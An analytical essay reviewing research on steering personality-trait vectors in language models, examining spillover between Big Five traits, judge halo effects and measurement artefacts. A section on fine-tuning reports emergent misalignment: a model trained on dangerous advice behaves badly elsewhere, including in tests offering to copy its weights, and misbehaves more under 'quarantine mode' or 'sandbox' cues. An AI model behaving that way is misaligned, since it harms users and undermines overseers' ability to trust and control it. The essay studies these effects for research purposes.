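*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026), a follow-up to the same group's 2025 study of trait directions, measures how steering one trait affects all five. The researchers steered Llama 3 8B and Mistral's similarly sized Ministral 8B up and down by equal amounts on each trait, and asked each model interview questions based on the Big Five Inventory (BFI). GPT-4o-mini then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on every trait. The results are differences between ratings under upward and downward steering, so the largest possible shift is 4 points.

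They did this with the original vectors, which overlap, and with five modified sets. One modification, hard orthonormalisation, replaces the five vectors with the nearest set of mutually perpendicular vectors. The table gives the shift in the steered trait, followed by the largest shift in any other trait.

| Steered trait | Llama, original | Llama, orthogonal | Ministral, original | Ministral, orthogonal |
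|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9; neuroticism −3.0 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.1; agreeableness 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9; agreeableness 2.6 | 2.2; neuroticism −2.0 | 2.4; agreeableness 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0; neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0; neuroticism −2.5 | 3.1; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3; conscientiousness 2.8 | 3.7; neuroticism −3.1 | 2.7; neuroticism −3.3 | 2.8; neuroticism −2.3 |
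| Neuroticism | 3.1; agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2; agreeableness −3.1 | 0.7; extraversion −1.2 | −0.1; extraversion −1.1 |

With the original vectors, the largest side effect was about as big as the intended effect, and sometimes bigger. Making the vectors orthogonal only reduced it to about 90% of the intended effect. The neuroticism vector hardly affected neuroticism in Ministral. The paper's summary gives its last shift as 0.1, but the detailed results give −0.13, so the 0.7 for the original vector may also be missing a minus sign.

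Geometry explains part of the spillover that remains after the vectors are made orthogonal. Suppose the five original vectors all have a cosine of 0.39 with one another, the average in the 2025 study. Each then has a cosine of 0.72 with their common average. In the nearest orthogonal set, each vector still has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with that average. Orthogonalising therefore leaves the whole shared direction in the set, spread across the five vectors. Removing it would require subtracting it from every vector, which none of the researchers' modifications does.

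The next table lists all the shifts for the orthogonal vectors, with Llama before the slash and Ministral after it. Neuroticism is reversed both as a target and as an outcome, so a positive number always means a shift in the desirable direction.

| Steered towards | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Emotional stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.90 / 3.10 | 1.90 / 2.30 | 3.00 / 2.70 | 2.70 / 2.80 | 3.00 / 2.50 |
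| Conscientiousness | 1.44 / 1.11 | 2.89 / 2.44 | −1.11 / 0.67 | 2.56 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 1.56 |
| Extraversion | 1.88 / 2.38 | −0.38 / 2.13 | 3.00 / 3.25 | 1.25 / 3.00 | 2.50 / 1.63 |
| Agreeableness | 2.89 / 2.00 | 2.78 / 0.56 | 2.44 / 2.22 | 3.67 / 2.78 | 3.11 / 2.33 |
| Emotional stability | 1.38 / 0.50 | 2.50 / 0.88 | 1.63 / 1.13 | 3.13 / 0.50 | 3.25 / −0.13 |

Of the 40 side effects, 38 are in the desirable direction. They average 64% of the intended effect in Llama and 68% in Ministral, excluding Ministral's failed neuroticism vector. This is about twice what human correlations would predict. Side effects this large don't fit Bhandari and colleagues' description of the traits as sharing a "slightly coupled subspace".

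A single dimension still doesn't fit the results. In Llama, steering towards conscientiousness made the model less extraverted, and steering towards extraversion made it slightly less conscientious. But both traits rose when the researchers steered towards openness, agreeableness or emotional stability. If all five traits load positively on one factor, raising that factor can't lower any of them.

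If a single dimension moved all the traits, the ratio between two traits' movements would stay the same whichever other trait was steered, but it also varies. When the researchers steered Llama towards openness, conscientiousness moved 0.63 times as far as extraversion, compared with 1.14 times as far for agreeableness and 1.53 times for emotional stability. In Ministral, the three ratios were 0.85, 0.25 and 0.78. A single dimension also predicts that if two traits are steered in turn, and the other trait's movement is divided by the steered trait's each time, the two ratios multiply to 1. In Llama, the product was 0.82 for agreeableness and emotional stability, which is close to 1, but only 0.05 for conscientiousness and extraversion.

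So the vectors seem to share a large evaluative effect, plus effects that differ from trait to trait. It is less clear how much of the shared effect comes from the model and how much from the measurement.

The model apparently answered only the interview questions about the steered trait, not the full questionnaire, and the judge then rated those answers on all five traits. In the published numbers, every shift was a multiple of one tenth when the researchers steered openness. For conscientiousness and agreeableness nearly all were multiples of one ninth, and for extraversion and neuroticism they were multiples of one eighth. The denominators match the BFI, which has ten statements for openness, nine each for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and eight each for extraversion and neuroticism.

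If so, GPT-4o-mini had to judge how anxious the model was from its answers about art and new ideas. A judge with so little evidence may well rate a pleasant answer favorably on every trait, much as human raters do under the halo effect. Each shift would also be based on only eight to ten pairs of answers.

Inconsistent judging is an unlikely explanation, because two of the modifications each produced a set of fully orthogonal vectors, the two sets appear to be almost identical, and each of the 25 shifts in Llama differed by at most 0.25 points between them. But the judge could still have a halo effect, consistently letting its impression of one trait influence its ratings of the others.

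The steering was also strong enough to damage the text. After the researchers made the vectors orthogonal, fluency for openness fell from 5.0 to 4.4 under upward steering and from 3.8 to 2.8 under downward steering. Damaged text probably looks disorganised and distressed, whichever trait the researchers are lowering. This would add to the spillover, since each shift is the upward result minus the downward one.

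### A less even way to divide the shared direction

Greedy orthogonalisation, one of the other modifications, gave a more specific result that deserves a follow-up. This method takes the vectors in order and removes from each whatever that vector shares with earlier ones. Unlike the symmetric method, it can concentrate the shared direction in some vectors and leave others nearly free of it.

In Llama, this method reversed the conscientiousness and extraversion vectors, so adding them lowered the traits they should have raised. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the order of the vectors destroyed their meaning, but a researcher can still use a reversed vector by subtracting it. With its sign corrected, the conscientiousness vector raised conscientiousness by 3.00 points and changed openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by no more than 0.22, but it lowered extraversion by 2.33.

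The conscientiousness result is what we would expect if the method had removed the evaluative part and left something like sober diligence. The agreeableness vector also became more specific in Llama, with side effects averaging 40% of the intended effect, compared with 76% for the symmetric method. But the conscientiousness result did not recur in Ministral, where agreeableness rose as much as conscientiousness did. With only about nine answers per condition, the result could be a fluke.

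### Much smaller side effects in another study

Feng and colleagues found far less spillover when they tested selected pairs of traits. Their vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a cosine of 0.60, so changing one trait seemed likely to affect the other. Adding the nervous vector at a strength of 2 raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2, so the side effect was 18% of the main effect. At a strength of 1, nervousness rose by 32.6 points and carelessness by 7.7, which is 24% of the main effect.

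The cosine between the nervous and careless vectors was a poor predictor of the nervous vector's effect on carelessness. Adding the careless vector at a strength of 1 raised carelessness by 81 points. If effects were proportional to cosines, the nervous vector would have raised it by about 49. The difference may arise because steering often has little effect until it is strong enough. A large overlap between directions therefore need not produce a large overlap in behaviour.

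Openness and neuroticism provide the clearest contrast with the previous study, in which steering Llama towards openness lowered neuroticism by as much as it raised openness. Here, the vector for "inventive" raised inventiveness by 25.1 points but lowered nervousness by only 0.2. Nervousness had little room to fall, but inventiveness had plenty, and the "nervous" vector barely changed it, from 63.3 to 63.1, while raising nervousness by 32.6 points.

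Another test varied the strength of the compassion vector while keeping the "outgoing" vector fixed. Each unit of compassion moved agreeableness by 5.3 points on average and extraversion by 0.6. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that the two traits are causally independent. This conclusion is too strong, because the outgoing vector had already raised extraversion to about 85 and agreeableness was already at 91. The test also covers only one pair of traits, and a one-factor model could fit the ratio of about one to nine by giving extraversion a low loading.

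Measurement may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues had the judge score one trait at a time against a written description, which makes a general impression less likely to affect the scores. Three human experts rated 200 of the answers, and their average ratings correlated at 0.91 with the judge's scores. This supports the judge's ratings of the intended traits, but the experts did not check whether a change in one trait influenced the judge's ratings of the others. The studies also used different training text and vectors, and nobody seems to have measured both sets of vectors the same way.

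### When every edit has the same effect

An edit can also change behaviour regardless of which trait it targets. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* shows how easily this effect could be mistaken for a shared dimension. The paper studies five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk and deference to the user. The researcher gave a Qwen model 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help.

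All five vectors made the model more autonomous and less deferential, although they were nearly orthogonal. The effects on autonomy ranged from 0.52 to 1.29 standard deviations. The persistence and risk vectors had the two largest effects, and both changed autonomy more than the traits they targeted. The paper concludes that the model has one "agency axis", the choice between acting and asking.

However, the paper counts the model as autonomous whenever it does not ask the user for help, so a model that stops using tools altogether gets the maximum autonomy score. At a strength of 5, the autonomy vector eliminated tool use in all 50 tasks. Even in its best condition, the risk vector left the model using no tools in 70% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering. The effects on deference are not independent evidence, because the paper computes that score from the same requests for help.

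The direction of the effects is also suspicious. The researcher built the deference vector from examples of high deference, so adding it should have made the model ask for help more often, but the model asked less often. Perhaps any large disturbance stops this model from asking for help.

The number of actions the model took without asking is better evidence for a shared effect. The autonomy, deference and tool-use vectors increased it by 1.00, 0.75 and 0.62 standard deviations, respectively. This fits a single dimension, but the kinds of actions differed. Under the autonomy vector, 48% of the model's tool calls ran code, while under the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches.

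According to the paper, most of the vectors also act at different layers, so cosines between them mean little. Only the tool-use and risk vectors share a layer, and their cosine is −0.065. Studies that edit Big Five traits should add random vectors of the same length as a control. If random vectors also make a model look colder, messier and more anxious, the shared effect isn't evidence about personality.

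### Training each vector to allow for the others

Sequential adaptive steering, the method in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, tries to prevent interference between steering vectors that are applied together. The researchers train a classifier to separate high from low examples of one trait and use its weights as the first vector. They train the next classifier on a mix of ordinary activations and activations steered by random amounts with the first vector, so it has to learn to ignore whatever the first vector changes. They repeat this for each further trait.

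They then tried to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. This is a good test of the one-dimension hypothesis because the first change is desirable and the other two are undesirable, so no movement along a single good-versus-bad dimension could produce all three.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
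| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Separately trained vectors | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential adaptive steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

All three traits moved as intended, each by about half the distance to the end of the scale. The adaptive vectors raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, much less than the separately trained vectors did.

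This is good evidence that the traits can move apart, at least in the model's self-reports. The separately trained vectors shifted the traits much less, as we would expect if the vectors opposed each other along a shared direction. But they also damaged the text far more, which could explain the smaller shifts.

The results don't show whether the method prevents spillover to openness and conscientiousness, the two traits it didn't steer. The paper gives numbers only for the three steered traits and shows the other two in a plot. For edits to a single trait, it reports only that trait. The researchers also chose the steering strengths to maximise the same kind of score they report, which probably makes the method look better than it would on a new questionnaire.

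The method may also put the shared direction into the first vector, as greedy orthogonalisation can. The first classifier has no earlier vectors to account for, so it can learn a general difference between pleasant and unpleasant speakers. Training the five vectors in several orders would show whether the first trait always has the largest side effects.

### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

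There is less evidence about spillover from edits to a model's weights, because researchers often measure only the trait they wanted to change. Feng and colleagues compare their steering with fine-tuning on PersonalityBench, where the two methods score 9.60 and 9.61. These scores measure only how strongly a model expresses the high and low ends of the target trait, so one method could change the other four traits much more than the other method does without affecting the comparison.

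*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* also tried preference training, but the trained model was virtually indistinguishable from the original, so this result provides little evidence about whether changing one trait changes the others.

Training on harmful examples has larger side effects. A model that learns to give bad advice on a few topics may then behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This resembles what we would expect if traits moved together along a single good-versus-bad dimension.

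O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, produced this effect in a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model. They fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. The model then gave harmful answers to 49% of new questions on those topics. Its misalignment rate averaged 41% on six other tests, which covered areas including its stated goals, its compliance with forbidden requests and its response to an offer to copy its weights elsewhere.

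To stop the harmful behaviour from spreading, they first taught another copy of the model a new word, using documents that describe AI systems behaving badly only in a special mode with that name. They then put the model in this mode while training it to give bad advice, and tested it without the word. The two rates fell to 21% and 17%.

In some versions of the training data, the advice was written in German, capital letters, verse or Shakespearean English. These styles still carried over to other questions, even with the intervention. So whether a trained behaviour spreads depends partly on how the model connects it with its context, and two things learned from the same replies can spread to different degrees.

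The barrier was also incomplete, since the rates rose to 51% and 37% when a prompt told the model that it was in "quarantine mode" without using the new word. O'Brien and colleagues found smaller increases for "sandbox" and "simulation". Researchers should therefore give such a model personality questionnaires both with and without these cues.

Misalignment rates are still only indirect evidence about the Big Five. Dangerous advice is both careless and unkind, so training on it doesn't edit just one trait. The tests also measure bad behaviour, so they would miss a change that was neither good nor bad. The training would support a single dimension of personality only if it lowered openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness together and raised neuroticism. A reckless adviser could easily be careless and callous but still bold, sociable and calm.

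Feng and colleagues measured how steering with ten trait vectors affects safety, and their results are evidence against a single broad dimension. Without steering, 25.3% of harmful requests got an unsafe answer. If bad personality and unsafe behaviour lay on one dimension, the five desirable vectors should lower this rate and the five undesirable ones should raise it.

| Trait | Desirable vector | Change in unsafe answers | Undesirable vector | Change in unsafe answers |
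|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | inventive | +4.5 points | consistent | −4.8 points |
| Conscientiousness | dependable | −0.4 | careless | +3.8 |
| Extraversion | outgoing | +1.2 | solitary | −1.3 |
| Agreeableness | compassionate | −1.2 | self-interested | +0.6 |
| Neuroticism | calm | −0.3 | nervous | −4.2 |

Only five of the ten changes are in the predicted direction. Most are small, but three of the four largest are in the opposite direction, and the content of the traits could explain them. A nervous or conventional model would plausibly refuse more requests, while an inventive one might find more ways to comply. Some of the vectors barely changed their own traits, though. The dependable and calm vectors each added less than a point to scores that were already above 93, so their small effects on safety are very weak evidence either way.

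### How a change in answering style can look like spillover

An edit that only makes a model readier to agree changes its trait scores on any questionnaire with an unbalanced key, such as the 50-item IPIP form. If every answer rises by Δ*b*, and a scale has *n*₊ forward items and *n*₋ reverse-keyed ones, the trait score changes by

Δ*T* = Δ*b* (*n*₊ − *n*₋) / (*n*₊ + *n*₋)

If a model agrees one point more with every statement on the BFI, its openness score rises by 0.6 points, because eight of the ten openness statements are forward-keyed and two are reverse-keyed. Extraversion and neuroticism each have five forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed statements, so they rise by 0.25. Agreeableness and conscientiousness each have five forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed statements, so they rise by 0.11. A researcher could easily misread this pattern as evidence that making a model more agreeable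 had also made it more open and outgoing. The rise in neuroticism would reveal the error, because neuroticism should fall if the traits move along a single good-versus-bad dimension.

Other style changes are harder to spot. An edit may make the model answer 5 where it would have answered 4, and 1 where it would have answered 2. It may also make the answers noisier, which pulls averages towards 3. The table shows the effect of each change on an invented model that starts with a desirable profile. "More extreme" increases every score's distance from 3 by 20%, and "noisier" replaces half the answers with random digits.

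| Trait | Starting score | Readier to agree by 0.5 | More extreme | Noisier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.2 | +0.30 | +0.24 | −0.60 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.4 | +0.06 | +0.28 | −0.70 |
| Extraversion | 3.4 | +0.13 | +0.08 | −0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 4.4 | +0.06 | +0.28 | −0.70 |
| Neuroticism | 1.8 | +0.13 | −0.24 | +0.60 |

Most tuned models start with a desirable profile, so they look better on every trait when their answers become more extreme and worse on every trait when their answers become noisier. Either change looks like movement along a good-versus-bad dimension. Reverse-keyed items don't prevent this, because the flattering answers to them also become more extreme or more random. Almost any edit that damages a model could therefore seem to give it a worse character.

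Testing the same edit on personas with undesirable profiles would help show whether it raises a general factor or just makes answers more extreme or noisier. More extreme answers make a cold, messy persona look worse, and noise makes it look better. An edit that raises a general factor should improve personas with both desirable and undesirable profiles, provided their scores have room to rise.

Having a judge rate written answers avoids the numbered scale but has a similar weakness. If an edit makes a model more enthusiastic, the judge may rate it as more extraverted because of the exclamation marks, and then as kinder and more curious too. Judges could rate pairs of answers that say the same thing in a lively and a flat style, which would show how much style alone can shift the ratings.

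### A test that could decide between the explanations

A decisive experiment would edit each of the five traits in both directions and measure all five every time. Researchers should report the upward and downward changes separately, because the difference between them can hide that a trait moved in only one direction. Adding random vectors of the same length as the edits would show what any disturbance of that size does to the model.

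The edits should be weak enough to keep the text fluent and the scores away from the ends of the scale. In Llama, steering towards agreeableness moved that trait by 3.67 of a possible 4 points. With edits this strong, every trait that responds at all approaches the limit, and unequal effects start to look equal. Starting from personas with scores near the middle of the scale would leave room for scores to rise or fall.

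Each persona should then rate a balanced set of statements, one per session, and also choose between pairs of equally desirable statements. A rise in all five traits changes the ratings but hardly affects the choices. The predictions below are for an edit that raises a model's rated agreeableness, and they use the BFI for the ratings.

| What the edit changes | Ratings of the other four traits | Choices between matched statements |
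|---|---|---|
| a general factor only | all move in the desirable direction, in fixed ratios | little change |
| agreeableness only | no change | agreeableness rises relative to the others |
| traits as they correlate in people | smaller, uneven changes | agreeableness rises, but by less |
| readiness to agree | openness rises most, and neuroticism rises too | no change |
| preference for extreme answers | all move away from the midpoint | answers move towards both ends |

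To test for fixed ratios, researchers could estimate the loadings from edits to three of the traits and use them to predict the side effects of editing the other two. This is a stricter test than fitting the loadings to all the results at once. If a side effect varies between personas with a standard deviation of half the main effect, 100 personas would give its average a standard error of 5% of the main effect. That is precise enough to distinguish a side effect of 31%, the average for human correlations, from one close to 100%.

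If all the ratings moved together but the choices did not change, the edit would have changed the model's overall level. That change could be a real improvement or just a more flattering self-description. If blind observers of the model's ordinary conversations saw no change in tidiness or calm, the spillover to those traits would be only in the self-report.

Researchers should also repeat the edits with vectors built from equally desirable examples of high and low levels of each trait. If those vectors still changed the target traits but affected the other traits much less, the original spillover would have come mainly from the desirability of the examples.

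The experiment should cover several models, because results already differ between Llama and Ministral, and it should include fine-tuning as well as steering. Increasing diligence made only one of the two models less outgoing, and a neuroticism vector that worked in one had almost no effect on neuroticism in the other.
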